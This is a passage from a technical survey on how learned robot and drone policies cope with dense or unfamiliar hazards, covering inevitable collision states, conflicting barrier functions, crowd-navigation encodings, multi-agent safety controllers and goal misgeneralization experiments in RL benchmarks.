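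Suppose a box-shaped drone 0.5 m wide flies at 10 m/s and can accelerate at up to 5 m/s² in any direction, so it can brake, swerve or do some of each. It first sees a square pillar 0.6 m wide when the pillar is 6 m ahead. Stopping takes $v^2/2a$ = 10 m, so the drone can't stop in time. But it only has to move 0.55 m sideways to miss the pillar. That takes $\sqrt{2\times0.55/5}\approx 0.47$ seconds, or 4.7 m of travel, so it swerves past in time.

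Suppose two of these pillars stand side by side, 0.4 m apart, and the drone is heading for the middle of the gap, which is too narrow for it. The drone could easily avoid either pillar alone by shifting 5 cm, and it could wait until it was 1.4 m away to start. With both pillars there, it has to shift 1.05 m to one side to go around them. That takes 6.5 m of travel, or 6.3 m with the best combination of braking and swerving, but the drone has only 6 m. If it brakes as hard as it can, it still hits the pillars at 6.3 m/s.

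The drone was therefore in an inevitable collision state for the pair of pillars, though not for either pillar alone. In general, the inevitable collision states of two hazards include all those of each hazard and can include others.

| Pillars side by side, 0.4 m apart | Sideways shift needed | Travel needed to swerve at 10 m/s | Highest safe speed if first seen at 6 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 m | 4.7 m | 12.8 m/s |
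| 2 | 1.05 m | 6.5 m | 9.3 m/s |
| 3 | 1.55 m | 7.9 m | 7.7 m/s |
| Long row | No way round | – | 7.7 m/s |

The last column is for a drone that either swerves or brakes, whichever works at the higher speed. Combining the two raises the limit by less than half a metre per second. With three or more pillars, braking works at the higher speed, and the limit no longer falls as pillars are added.

A drone that trained among isolated pillars could fly at 12 m/s without ever hitting one, and any reward for speed would encourage it to fly that fast. At the same speed, it would be certain to crash into a row of pillars, even though it can still dodge a single pillar as well as before. Slowing down helps a great deal because stopping distance grows with the square of speed, while swerving distance grows only in proportion to speed. At 5 m/s the drone can stop in 2.5 m, so the row is no longer dangerous.

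### Safe sets that conflict

Control engineers meet the same problem when they try to guarantee safety by calculation. A common tool is the control barrier function, which gives each state *x* a number *h*(*x*) that is zero or less inside a set where the agent can remain safely. The controller may choose only actions *u* for which

$$\dot h(x,u)\le \alpha\bigl(-h(x)\bigr)$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which *h* changes and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Deep inside the set the agent is free to do almost anything. At the edge, *h* must not increase at all. When there are several obstacles, engineers often build one function for each, and the controller looks for the action closest to what the agent wanted that satisfies every condition.

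When there are several hazards, there may be no action that avoids them all. *Compositions of Multiple Control Barrier Functions Under Input Constraints* (Breeden and Panagou, 2022) gives a small example with two straight walls that meet in a corner. An agent moves straight towards the corner at speed 1 and can accelerate by at most 1 along each axis. If the walls meet at a right angle, then at a distance of 0.25 from the corner the agent must brake fully and accelerate fully downwards to avoid the upper wall, but brake fully and accelerate fully upwards to avoid the lower one. It can do either, but not both. Stopping by braking alone takes a distance of 0.5, so the agent will crash whichever barrier functions are used.

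*Composing Control Barrier Functions for Complex Safety Specifications* (2023) states that each safety condition may have an action that satisfies it while no single action satisfies them all. This is a problem when an agent must avoid several hazards at once. *SafeSpace* (2026) considers an agent that only has to remain in one safe set or another. That combination is safe because, wherever the agent is, it can follow the controller of a set that contains it. If the agent had to remain in both sets at once, the action that keeps it in one might take it out of the other.

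Breeden and Panagou also describe when engineers can safely treat obstacles one at a time. They can do so when the edges of the safe sets never meet, so the agent is never at the limit for two obstacles at once, or when the conditions push the agent in compatible directions. In the second case, engineers can design each function for an agent weaker than the real one, which under certain conditions leaves enough acceleration in reserve to satisfy the other conditions too. This restricts the agent to a smaller safe set than necessary. Two pillars with a narrow gap between them fit neither case, because avoiding either one pushes the drone towards the other.

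A learned policy usually has no explicit barrier functions, but it has the same problem. If no action is safe with respect to both walls, the policy can't choose a safe one.

### The critical speed of a forest

How much density is too much depends on speed. Karaman and Frazzoli (2012), in *High-speed Flight in an Ergodic Forest*, worked out the relationship for an idealized bird. The bird flies forward at a constant speed, can move sideways at up to a fixed speed, and can change its sideways speed instantly. It knows every tree's position in advance. The trees have the same radius, and their positions are random and independent (a Poisson forest).

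They prove that there is a critical speed below which an endless collision-free path exists with probability one. Above that speed, with probability one, no such path exists, and the bird eventually hits a tree however well it plans. Other forests also have a critical speed, as long as distant parts of the forest are nearly independent, the bird flies in the same way everywhere, and it can retrace any path at a lower speed.

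This happens because the two-pillar effect repeats across many trees. In front of each tree is a wedge-shaped region, called its shadow, from which the bird can no longer avoid hitting that tree. Where the edges of two shadows cross, the bird can't escape between them, so a crash is also unavoidable from a further region in front of both. This new shadow can combine with others in the same way. Above the critical speed, the combined shadows cover the whole forest, leaving no safe starting point.

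For the Poisson forest, Karaman and Frazzoli also derive bounds on the critical speed. Let ρ be the number of trees per unit area, *r* their radius and ν the bird's forward speed divided by its maximum sideways speed. The bounds depend on

$$\frac{\rho r^2(\nu^2+1)}{2\nu}$$

which is roughly $\rho r^2\nu/2$ for a fast bird. If this quantity is below about 0.07, an endless safe path exists, and if it is above about 2.2, none does. For fast flight, doubling the number of trees therefore halves both bounds on the critical speed, while doubling the radius of the trunks divides them by four.

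These bounds are far apart. The upper bound is very loose, since it rules out sustaining any forward speed only once ρ*r*² exceeds 2.2, a density at which the trunks would cover about 99.9% of the ground. To locate the transition more closely, Karaman and Frazzoli simulated forests of about 50,000 trees, with 200 random forests for each combination of density and speed. The hopeless regions spread rapidly near the critical speed, as the theory predicts.

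The formula also shows that a safety margin makes a path through a crowded place less likely to exist. A large bird among thin trees is equivalent to a point-sized bird among thicker ones, so clearance counts as extra radius. If trunk and drone together have a radius of 0.55 m, requiring another 0.5 m of clearance raises the effective radius to 1.05 m. This affects whether a path exists as much as multiplying the number of trees by 3.6. The margins that protected Hao's robot arm from thicker pillars would be a handicap in a crowded place.

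Two of the assumptions affect how the result applies to real drones. The bird knows where every tree is in advance, so the impossibility result applies even more strongly to a drone that sees only a few metres ahead. But the bird can't brake, while a drone that can brake could slow down in front of a thicket. The threshold therefore marks when an agent can't keep up its speed, and it may not constrain an agent that has learned to slow down.

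The theorem also concerns endless flights. Above the upper bound, the chance of surviving for a time *T* falls exponentially with *T*, so short test flights can succeed in a forest where long ones are bound to fail. Averages over different sites can also be misleading. Karaman and Frazzoli construct a forest that is sparse with probability *q* and dense otherwise. An endless path exists with probability exactly *q*, so a figure of 80% would not describe either the sparse forest or the dense one.

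*Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild* (2021) reports tests of drones flying 40 m through simulated forests at different speeds. The forests had one tree per 25 m², with trunks about 0.6 m thick. At 3 m/s, the learned policy and all the methods it was compared with completed every run. The learned policy still completed every run at 5 m/s, and it completed 60% at 10 m/s, where the other methods completed none. The 60% figure is rough because there were only ten random forests, and the failures may be due as much to slow perception or imprecise control as to a lack of safe paths. But the forests were the same for all methods, so most methods failed at 10 m/s among trees they had all avoided at 3 m/s.

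### The freezing robot problem

A robot that slows down to stay safe when hazards are dense completes less of its task, and in a moving crowd it may complete none of it. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the freezing robot problem, in which the surroundings become so complex that the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless evasive manoeuvres.

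One obvious possible cause is uncertainty about where people will go. A typical planner predicts each person's path separately, and the further ahead it predicts, the larger the area where each person might be, until these areas cover the whole room. Many researchers therefore tried to make the predictions more precise, which does help in sparse crowds.

Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that even perfect prediction of every person's path can't be enough. If the robot treats these paths as fixed, it must fit its own path into the space they leave. That space shrinks with each person who enters the room, and shrinks further if the robot is uncertain about their paths. At some density, no space is left. Even a few people walking shoulder to shoulder can block a corridor.

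People get through such crowds by making room for each other, so Trautman's planner predicts the paths of the robot and the people jointly. It starts from separate predictions and multiplies them by a term that makes a combination of paths less likely the closer any two of them come. The robot then follows its own path from the most likely combination. Trautman rejected simply assuming that everyone will give way, because that would make the robot aggressive and possibly dangerous. If someone doesn't cooperate, the joint prediction soon reflects the evidence of that, and the robot goes round them.

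Trautman tested these planners in 488 runs in a university cafeteria at busy times. At close to one person per square metre, the best version of the cooperative planner did about as well as humans steering the robot by remote control. A planner that predicted people's movements well but did not account for cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. A widely used reactive method was inadequate above 0.55 people per square metre. Freezing could also be harmful. In one run, the robot hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way. The tests covered only one cafeteria. Overhead cameras tracked the people, so a robot that relies on its own sensors may reach its limit at a lower density.

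Geometric planners stall for much the same reason as conflicting barrier functions. Each person rules out some of the robot's possible velocities, and in a dense crowd there are often none left, as Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026) point out in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*. Even a controller with a safety proof can get stuck. In one task that Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested in *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control*, their controller kept 97.6% of agents safe, but without a learned planner to coordinate them, only 49.2% also reached their goals.

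*Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments*, by Althoff, Althoff and colleagues, links freezing to inevitable collision states. A crowd creates so many of these states that a robot avoiding them all has to stop and wait too often. The paper proposes estimating the probability of a collision from each state instead, so that the robot can keep moving if its operator accepts some risk. This compromise seems reasonable for a slow robot that might brush against someone, but much less so for a fast or heavy one.

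A robot cannot cooperate with pillars, because they never step aside. Cooperation also matters little in a sparse crowd, where the robot can go around each person. A policy trained in a sparse crowd therefore has little chance to learn the cooperation that a dense crowd requires.

### When more hazards only add encounters

More hazards do not always mean a harder kind of problem. If an agent can finish dealing with one hazard before the next one matters, and every gap it needs is wide enough for it and its safety margin, extra hazards only add encounters. Cost then rises in proportion to the number of hazards, as in the budget example.

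A drone needs more space between obstacles than it takes to clear the first one, because it must also stop drifting sideways. In the pillar example, the drone is still drifting at 2.3 m/s after moving 0.55 m sideways, and cancelling the drift takes as much distance again. The complete dodge covers about 9.4 m forwards and 1.1 m sideways. In a random forest with one tree per 100 m², a drone that dodged without looking beyond the first tree would hit another during the manoeuvre about 10% of the time, rising to about 34% with one tree per 25 m². At 3 m/s, the dodge takes only 2.8 m forwards, and the collision rate in the denser forest is about 12%.

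When hazards are scattered at random, doubling their density doubles the number an agent meets in a given area, but it quadruples the number of close pairs and multiplies the number of close groups of three by eight. A sparse training world therefore contains some close pairs, but far fewer than a dense world where the agent may later work. Failures caused by single hazards should rise in proportion to density, and failures caused by combinations should rise faster. ClearNav's collision rate rose less than proportionally between 30 and 80 obstacles, which shows no sign of the faster rise expected from combinations. However, a flight that ends in a collision meets no further obstacles, which may hide some of the effect.

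The arrangement of hazards can matter more than their number. Ten extra pillars scattered over a field may only make the robot swerve more often, while a single pillar in the only doorway can make the task impossible. If the hazards are zones that the robot can drive through, as in Safety-Gymnasium, closing the last gap forces it either to enter a zone or to give up on the goal. Its choice then depends on how heavily it learned to weigh entering hazards against reaching the goal during training.

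## How a policy represents a changing number of hazards

Most policy networks have a fixed number of inputs, but the number of hazards around an agent changes. A designer can encode the hazards in a fixed number of inputs or build a network that accepts any number. In both cases, a denser scene can produce inputs unlike any in training. The policy may then fail even though every hazard is of a familiar kind and there is room to avoid them all.

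### Empty slots that suddenly fill

The simplest design gives each hazard a slot in the input. With 20 slots of four numbers each, two for relative position and two for relative velocity, the network has 80 inputs for hazards. If only 12 hazards are present, the program fills the other eight slots with padding, a constant that usually represents a distant object.

Padding causes trouble in combination with normalization, a routine step that puts all inputs on a similar scale. During training, the software keeps a running mean μ and variance σ² for each input *x*, and the network receives

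$$\hat x=\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}}$$

where ε is a tiny constant, such as 10⁻⁸, that prevents division by zero. Suppose training never includes more than 16 hazards. The 17th slot then always holds the padding, so its variance is almost zero, and so is the value that reaches the network. Training adjusts a weight in proportion to the input it multiplies, so the weights on this slot stay close to their random starting values. When a 17th hazard appears, an input that differs from the padding by 1 can reach the network as 10,000, unless the software clips it. The network multiplies this number by weights that training hardly touched, and the result can drown out every other hazard.

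In *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, Zhang and colleagues show how much damage this does. Their simulated robot has 100 steps to reach a random goal in a 3 m by 3 m arena with walking pedestrians. Each training episode had a random number of pedestrians, from 11 to 16, and the zero-shot tests had up to 21. The encoding sorts pedestrians by distance, so the first slot always holds the nearest one. It also caps the number of slots it fills, leaving out pedestrians further away. The table gives the percentage of test episodes in which the robot reached its goal without a collision, with and without each feature.

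| Encoding | 11 pedestrians | 15 | 17 | 19 | 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted, with cap | 96.2 | 94.8 | 94.0 | 93.6 | 86.4 |
| Sorted, no cap | 96.2 | 94.8 | 25.4 | 5.6 | 2.0 |
| Unsorted, with cap | 39.0 | 27.0 | 24.4 | 19.2 | 14.8 |
| Unsorted, no cap | 39.0 | 27.0 | 7.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 |

The cap makes no difference with up to 15 pedestrians, so it is probably 16, the size of the largest training crowd. If so, one extra pedestrian, the one furthest from the robot, cut the success rate from 94.0% to 25.4%. A crowd of 17 was hardly more difficult than one of 15, since the robot with the cap did almost as well in both. Without the cap, results at 17 also varied widely between random seeds, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points, which is consistent with leftover random weights deciding the outcome.

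Sorting matters even at the training density. Without it, the same slot may hold someone nearby in one scene and someone across the arena in the next, and the policy never learned the task well.

A cap of 16 leaves five of the 21 pedestrians without a slot. To compensate, the encoding adds a few numbers that summarize the crowd, including the inverses of the smallest distances, the number of people within several radii, the average motion of those nearby, and a measure of how strongly the whole crowd presses on the robot. Zhang and colleagues call the encoding density-invariant, but one of these numbers is the pedestrian count divided by a constant. If all crowd sizes from 11 to 16 are equally common in training, a crowd of 21 is about 4.4 standard deviations above the training mean, which is unusual but far less extreme than a newly filled slot. If every training crowd had been the same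 size, this input would also have been constant in training and would have caused the same problem as an empty slot.

### How far the crowd robot extrapolates

The robot's training reward also included a term for keeping its distance from people. At each step it received $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$, the discounted change in a potential

$$\Phi(s)=-w\,d_{\text{goal}}-\eta(n)\,C(s)$$

where $d_{\text{goal}}$ is the distance to the goal, *w* a weight and *C* a sum of penalties for every pedestrian who is too close. In a dense crowd, *C* grows simply because more people are nearby, and it could come to outweigh the goal. The factor η therefore shrinks as the number *n* of nearby people rises. In a fully observed problem, a reward of this form doesn't change which policy is best and only helps the agent to find it. Zhang and colleagues claim no such guarantee for their robot, which observes only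 part of the scene.

They compared their method with variants of it and with five other methods. LSTM-RL receives the same neighbour encoding but processes it with a recurrent network, which has a memory. SARL and DS-RNN are earlier learned methods that combine information about neighbours, SARL with attention and DS-RNN with a structured recurrent network. ORCA and the social force model are planners that calculate a path from everyone's exact position and velocity. Each figure is again the percentage of 500 episodes in which the robot succeeded without a collision.

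| Method | 11 pedestrians | 15 | 17 | 19 | 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 96.2 | 94.8 | 94.0 | 93.6 | 86.4 |
| Distance term without η | 97.8 | 93.2 | 91.6 | 90.8 | 80.4 |
| No distance term | 95.8 | 95.6 | 92.6 | 88.0 | 79.6 |
| LSTM-RL | 91.2 | 85.8 | 83.6 | 80.8 | 74.8 |
| ORCA | 95.2 | 92.8 | 87.8 | 83.6 | 74.8 |
| Social force model | 42.6 | 40.6 | 36.4 | 30.0 | 29.0 |
| DS-RNN | 43.6 | 36.2 | 28.2 | 22.0 | 12.0 |
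| SARL | 47.0 | 34.0 | 28.0 | 16.6 | 9.8 |

The encoding accounts for most of this result. Without the distance term, the policy still succeeded in 79.6% of episodes at 21 pedestrians, whereas removing the cap reduced success to 2.0%. The distance term added 1.4 points at 17 pedestrians and 6.8 at 21. The gain at 21 is only suggestive, because success without the term had a standard deviation of 6.7 points across five seeds. The paper's advertised advantage of more than 60 points holds only against SARL and DS-RNN. Against LSTM-RL, which had the same encoding, the advantage was 11.6 points at 21 pedestrians.

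The robot froze (moved below a low speed threshold) in less than 1% of time steps at every density, and it reached the goal in more than 98% of episodes. So nearly all its failures at 21 pedestrians were collisions in episodes where it still reached the goal. ORCA, SARL and DS-RNN froze more often as the crowd grew.

These results test only a small extrapolation, since 21 pedestrians is just 1.3 times the densest training crowd. Success dropped 2.6 points between 11 and 19 pedestrians, then 7.2 points between 19 and 21, so a robot that copes with 21 people might still fail badly with 30.

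### Distance sensors and hidden hazards

A ring of distance readings doesn't need a separate slot for each hazard. Safety-Gymnasium's point robot has 16 readings per type of object however many objects there are, so an extra hazard never activates an unused input. But extra hazards make more readings high at once, a combination that may never have occurred in training if the hazards were scattered.

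The readings also lose information as hazards are added, because each one covers a sector and includes only the nearest object in it. At the full range of 3 units, a sector is about 1.2 units wide, so two hazards with a gap between them can look like one. The robot may have to get closer to tell whether there is a gap.

Some designs discard even more information. *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Safe Optimal Control* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2025) presents DGPPO, a method for training groups of robots. In several of its test environments, each robot sends out 32 evenly spaced rays to detect obstacles but passes only the 8 shortest to its network. When a robot is beside a long flat wall, all eight can land on the wall. The network then gets no reading of an obstacle on the robot's other side if it is more than about 1.4 times as far away as the wall. This does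 no harm when only one obstacle is nearby, but in a narrow passage the network may lack the reading that shows there is no room to swerve.

Cameras have a similar problem, because near objects hide those behind them. In *CMRL*, Hong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained a drone with a depth camera among pillars 10 to 50 cm thick, then tested it among pillars 4 to 5 m thick. They varied the spacing and compared their policy, also called CMRL, with MAVRL, an earlier learned method that they retrained in the same simulator. MAVRL reached the goal without a collision on 66% of flights at the widest spacing, 7 m, and on 33% at 6 m. CMRL's success rate fell from 83% to 74%.

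Hong and colleagues attribute MAVRL's decline to closely spaced pillars filling most of the camera's view. Closer pillars also leave narrower gaps. If the spacing is the minimum distance between centres, as is usual for this kind of random placement, the smallest gap between two pillars 4.5 m thick shrinks from 2.5 m to 1.5 m. However, CMRL lost only nine points under the same conditions, so most layouts must still have had a safe route.

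Memory can make up for some of what the camera can't see. CMRL compresses each depth image into 64 numbers and feeds them to a recurrent network, which learns to reconstruct both the current image and the one from a second earlier. Among the thick pillars, adding this memory raised success from 57% to 79%. CMRL's other new component trains the compression to reproduce an image in which obstacles are enlarged to allow for the drone's size, so that the 64 numbers retain dangerous edges. Adding that component raised success from 62% to 79%.

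Hong and colleagues suggest that memory is also why CMRL performed better at tight spacing. But CMRL's memory design comes from MAVRL, which already reconstructs a past image, so memory alone can't explain the difference between them. Testing each component at each spacing would help settle this, but the published results for single components are averages over all spacings.

### Attention spread over many neighbours

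Attention pooling accepts any number of hazards. A small network turns each hazard *j* into a list of features $f_j$ and a score $s_j$, and the policy receives the weighted average

$$\sum_j w_j f_j,\qquad w_j=\frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

The weights must add up to one, so each additional hazard takes some weight from the others, even when the dangerous hazards have high scores and should dominate the average. Suppose one hazard is about to hit the robot and has a score 3 higher than each of the harmless ones. Its weight is 80% among 5 harmless hazards, 50% among 20, and 25% among 60. The network recognizes the danger equally well in all three cases, but the dangerous hazard contributes less to the average that the policy receives as the number of harmless hazards grows.

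Averaging the hazards' features also discards the number of hazards, since ten hazards with identical features produce the same average as one. Designers can add the features up instead, but the sum grows with the number of hazards and may fall outside the range the rest of the network was trained on.

Zhang and colleagues cite this dilution as one reason SARL and DS-RNN did so badly in the crowd experiment, but their results don't isolate its effect. Both methods succeeded in fewer than half of episodes with 11 pedestrians, the smallest training crowd, so something other than extra density was already causing failures. A fairer test would take an attention network that works well at its training density and add only distant, harmless pedestrians.

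A network can also learn to ignore distant neighbours. In *GCBF+*, Zhang, So and colleagues (2024) measured attention weights in a swarm of robots that could sense up to 0.5 units away. The weights fell towards zero as a neighbour's distance approached that limit, although training did not explicitly require this. This helps keep distant objects from diluting the network's attention to nearby ones, but it helps less when the extra neighbours are all close.

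### Swarms that are larger but no denser

GCBF+ uses a graph network. The agent and everything it senses are nodes, including the other agents in a swarm, which are also hazards to one another. Each object within range has an edge to the agent. The same small network processes every edge, and attention combines the results, so an additional neighbour requires no new weights.

The method trains two of these networks together, one for the policy and one for a barrier function that depends only on an agent's neighbourhood. Its designers prove that if the barrier function meets its conditions everywhere, a swarm of any size that starts in the certified set will stay safe. The proof relies on a limit to how many agents can fit within sensing range without colliding, which means that even in a huge swarm, no safe neighbourhood is too big for the function to handle. A neighbour at the edge of sensing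 range must also have no effect on the function, so that the function's value doesn't jump when the neighbour arrives.

The theorem would cover a thousand agents if the learned function were correct everywhere, including in crowded neighbourhoods that never occurred in training. GCBF+ was trained with eight agents, so no agent had more than seven neighbours, but more than 80 can fit within range on a flat surface when agents have a radius of 0.05 and a range of 0.5. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that verifying the trained networks would be difficult and perhaps impossible.

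The paper's tests in open space did raise the density sharply. In two of the flat environments, 1,024 agents shared an 8 × 8 area, 32 times the training density. Agents placed at random there have about 12 others in range, compared with about 0.3 in training. The paper reports that with over 1,000 agents present, more than 80% avoided collisions. This was better than the other learned methods, but well short of what the theorem would guarantee for a valid barrier function. Fewer agents also reached their goals as density rose, because they blocked one another.

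In another of their tests, more than 98% of agents reached their goals safely with up to 1,024 agents and 128 obstacles, after training with 8 of each. This result is weaker than it sounds because the test areas were also much larger. The obstacles were never denser than in training, and the agents were at most twice as dense.

Tests of DGPPO, which learns without a model of how the agents move, show the difference between swarm size and density more clearly. Zhang and colleagues trained it with eight agents, then enlarged the swarm and its arena together.

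| Agents, at constant density | Agents that never collided |
|---|---|
| 8 | 100% |
| 32 | 98.7% |
| 128 | 98.2% |
| 512 | 98.5% |

From 32 agents upwards, safety hardly changed, as one would expect when each agent's surroundings stay much the same. A safety rate of 98.5% still means that about eight of the 512 agents collided. A graph network can process a denser neighbourhood without having learned what to do there. According to the paper, DGPPO can't be used at a significantly higher density than it trained on, because reinforcement learning is sensitive to such shifts.

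### What a fixed controller adds to a graph network

Guo and colleagues tested their agents at higher densities than in training, and the agents stayed almost perfectly safe. The researchers trained them with 3 agents and 3 obstacles on a flat map, or 3 agents and 6 obstacles in three dimensions, then tested them with up to 21 agents or 21 obstacles on maps of the same size. With 21 agents, the agent density was seven times that in training.

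Their system, HMM, has two layers. Every eight steps, a graph network chooses a nearby point for each agent to head for. Below it, a controller with no learned parameters converts this choice into movement. It requires the distance between an agent and each of its nearest neighbours to be at least

$$r_{\text{safe}}+d_0+\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where $r_{\text{safe}}$ is the distance at which they would collide, $d_0$ a small fixed margin, *v* the speed at which they are closing in and *a* the available braking. The controller tracks the spare clearance for each neighbour and removes any part of the requested movement that would take it below zero. The margin widens with speed because the formula says so, and the agent doesn't have to learn this from collisions.

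These tests remove parts of the system to measure what each layer contributes. Each cell lists the percentage of agents that never collided, then the percentage that also reached their goals. Without the graph planner, agents head straight for their goals.

| Task | Neither layer | Controller only | Both layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover a set of goals | 32 / 32 | 98 / 49 | 99.8 / 87 |
| Reach assigned goals | 62 / 60 | 99 / 71 | 99.7 / 72 |
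| Form a line | 33 / 33 | 97 / 48 | 99.7 / 86 |
| Assigned goals, steering like a bicycle | 61 / 59 | 97 / 55 | 98.6 / 65 |
| Drones, simple dynamics | 74 / 40 | 99.6 / 43 | 99.8 / 94 |
| Drones, realistic dynamics | 74 / 74 | 99 / 95 | 99.9 / 99 |

The controller provides nearly all of HMM's safety. The graph planner raises safety by less than three percentage points, but it raises the share of agents that both stay safe and reach their goals by up to 51 points. The comparison methods, which included DGPPO and other learned methods built on graph networks, became less safe as Guo and colleagues added agents to the map, while HMM's safety stayed close to 100%. This also suggests that HMM's safety comes mainly from the controller. HMM's graph network made it possible to run the planner with 21 agents, while the controller kept them apart.

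The controller's guarantee assumes that every agent starts safely, knows its neighbours' positions and velocities, and is physically able to make the correction. The proof also treats time as continuous, whereas the simulated controller acts in steps. Guo and colleagues attribute the remaining violations, under 2%, partly to these steps and imperfect sensing.

Two other assumptions become harder to meet as density rises. The controller considers only a fixed number of nearest neighbours, three in the published settings, and offers no protection against the rest. When a different neighbour becomes one of the nearest three, the agent may already be too close to it. The proof also requires the agent to have at least as many independent controls as constraints at their limit at once. On a flat map an agent has two controls, so the proof allows it to be at the limit with two neighbours but not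 three. With a third, there may be no movement that satisfies every condition, as with the two walls that meet in a corner, and the controller can only compromise. The near-perfect results suggest that this was rare with 21 agents on these maps. It should become more common as the space between agents shrinks, so it can't be predicted from the number of agents alone.

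## Unseen layouts: memorized routes or learned rules

A policy may not have learned to avoid hazards in general, even if its network can take in every hazard. An agent that trains repeatedly on the same levels can stay out of the lava by recognizing it or by remembering a safe route through each level. Both policies behave identically on those levels, so we can only tell which one the agent learned by testing it with lava in new places.

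### Small grids with one lava cell

The lava world of Leike and colleagues had a single training map. In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues varied the number of training maps, using the 5 × 5 grids with one lava cell and one goal. The agent earned 1 for reaching the goal, lost 1 for stepping on lava, and got nothing if it ran out of time. It saw the whole map in one version, while in the other it saw a 3 × 3 window and uncovered the rest by moving around. The same random process generated the training and test grids, so the test grids differed only in being new to the agent.

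The basic agent used deep Q-learning (DQN), which estimates the future reward of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. Kenton and colleagues trained it until it stopped improving. After training on 1,000 grids, it still walked into lava on some unseen ones, and no method they tried solved every unseen grid. If we ignore walls, there are 25 × 24 × 23 = 13,800 ways to place an agent, a lava cell and a goal, so 1,000 grids cover at most about 7% of them. In earlier work they cite, agents in similar grids generalized perfectly after training on 10,000.

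Agents reached the goal more often when they could see the whole map instead of a 3 × 3 window, but they ended up in the lava about as often. So hidden lava probably doesn't explain most of these failures. Even the 3 × 3 window shows the cells next to the agent, so the agent probably had the lava in view when it stepped on it.

Two additions reduced the number of catastrophes, even with very few training grids. One was an ensemble of nine DQNs, each trained separately with a different random start. The ensemble averages their value estimates before choosing an action. On an unfamiliar grid, a single network may give a high value to stepping into the lava, but the other eight are unlikely to make the same mistake.

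The other addition was a blocker, a separate classifier trained on the agent's past actions and whether each one led straight into lava. At test time, it blocked any action it classified as too dangerous, and the agent tried its next-best action. If every action was blocked, the episode ended. With more than 100 training grids, the agent with a blocker solved fewer unseen grids than the plain DQN, possibly because the blocker blocked too many safe actions.

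The blocker may generalize better because its task is easier. It only has to predict whether the next step is fatal, which depends on one neighbouring cell, while the value of an action depends on the positions of the goal, the walls and the lava together. One of an agent's networks can therefore learn a fairly general rule about lava while another still relies on familiar layouts.

### Why the remedies failed in CoinRun

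Kenton and colleagues then moved to CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels in which the agent runs and jumps to reach a coin. They removed every obstacle except lava and trained five PPO agents for each training set size (10, 25, 50 and 200 levels). Combining the five agents, by majority vote or by averaging their preferences, did not significantly reduce falls into lava on unseen levels, though it helped slightly with 10 training levels. They did not try the blocker in CoinRun.

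Their explanation is the delay between the mistake and the harm. In the grid, the agent dies one step after the wrong action. In CoinRun, it can take about five steps to land in the lava after a jump, and it can't change where it lands once it is in the air, so the jump puts it in an inevitable collision state. To avoid this, the agent has to learn how its speed and take-off point relate to lava some distance ahead, which is harder to learn from a few levels than "don't step on red". The blocker would have had trouble too, because it learned to recognize only actions that cause immediate harm.

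OATML, the Oxford research group behind the work, gives another suspected reason in a blog post. An ensemble chooses each action separately, so different members may determine the action at different steps. If one member would jump early and another late, the ensemble may do neither properly. This doesn't matter in a grid, where the agent has no momentum.

Both explanations are plausible, but the experiments don't isolate them because CoinRun also differed from the grids in its images, training algorithm, ensemble size and number of training levels. A version of CoinRun with shorter jumps would have been a more direct test.

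The ensemble was more useful as a warning signal. Kenton and colleagues combined the mean of the five agents' value estimates with their standard deviation, which measures how much the agents disagree, and tried to predict falls on 1,000 unseen levels. Disagreement improved the predictions for agents trained on 10 levels when the fall was one step away. It helped less at ten steps, or after training on more levels. But one step before landing in lava the agent is already in the air, so a human who took over then could do nothing.

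### Why several rules fit the same training levels

Two policies that act alike in every state they reach in training score the same in training, even if they would act differently elsewhere. Which one the network learns therefore depends on which rule is easier for it to learn. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls a level "distinguishing" if pursuing the intended goal and pursuing a substitute lead to different behaviour there. Applied to hazards, a level with lava on the usual route distinguishes "avoid lava" from "take the usual route".

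When training uses a cost budget, a few levels that distinguish the right rule from a wrong one may not be enough. Suppose these levels make up 2% of training and the wrong rule adds a cost of 100 in each. This raises the average cost by only 2. An agent that otherwise averages 20 stays within a budget of 25, so the budget doesn't force it to give up the wrong rule.

The clearest experiments on this problem are about goals rather than hazards. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun levels that always had the coin at the far right. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agents still dodged the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The training levels were far too varied for the agents to have memorized routes, but going right always led to the coin, so the agents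 could succeed without learning to seek it.

Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents also learned to find coins anywhere after training with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level. Agents needed more variety in a maze task, where Langosco and colleagues trained them to find cheese within a region in the upper right corner. The agents kept using location as a guide until that region was quite large.

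Their keys-and-chests experiment changed the numbers of objects instead of their positions. An agent moves through a maze, picks up keys and uses one key to open each chest. It earns a reward only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In testing there were twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, even though half of them were useless. Sometimes it even got stuck trying to reach the keys shown in its own inventory at the top of the screen.

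Langosco and colleagues describe the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. This goal may have been easier to learn because the agent encounters keys more often than it opens chests. When there are few keys and many chests, it produces nearly the right behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* classifies most levels with 3 keys and 10 chests as approximately non-distinguishing, and most levels with 10 keys and 3 chests as approximately distinguishing.

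The experiment with keys and chests involved no hazards, but it matters for safety because changing the ratio of familiar objects was enough to expose a wrong rule. A robot could learn a similarly wrong rule about hazards. If nearly every hazard zone in training has a vase beside it, the robot might avoid the zones by staying away from vases, and it would look safe until it encountered zones without vases.

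### How many training layouts are enough

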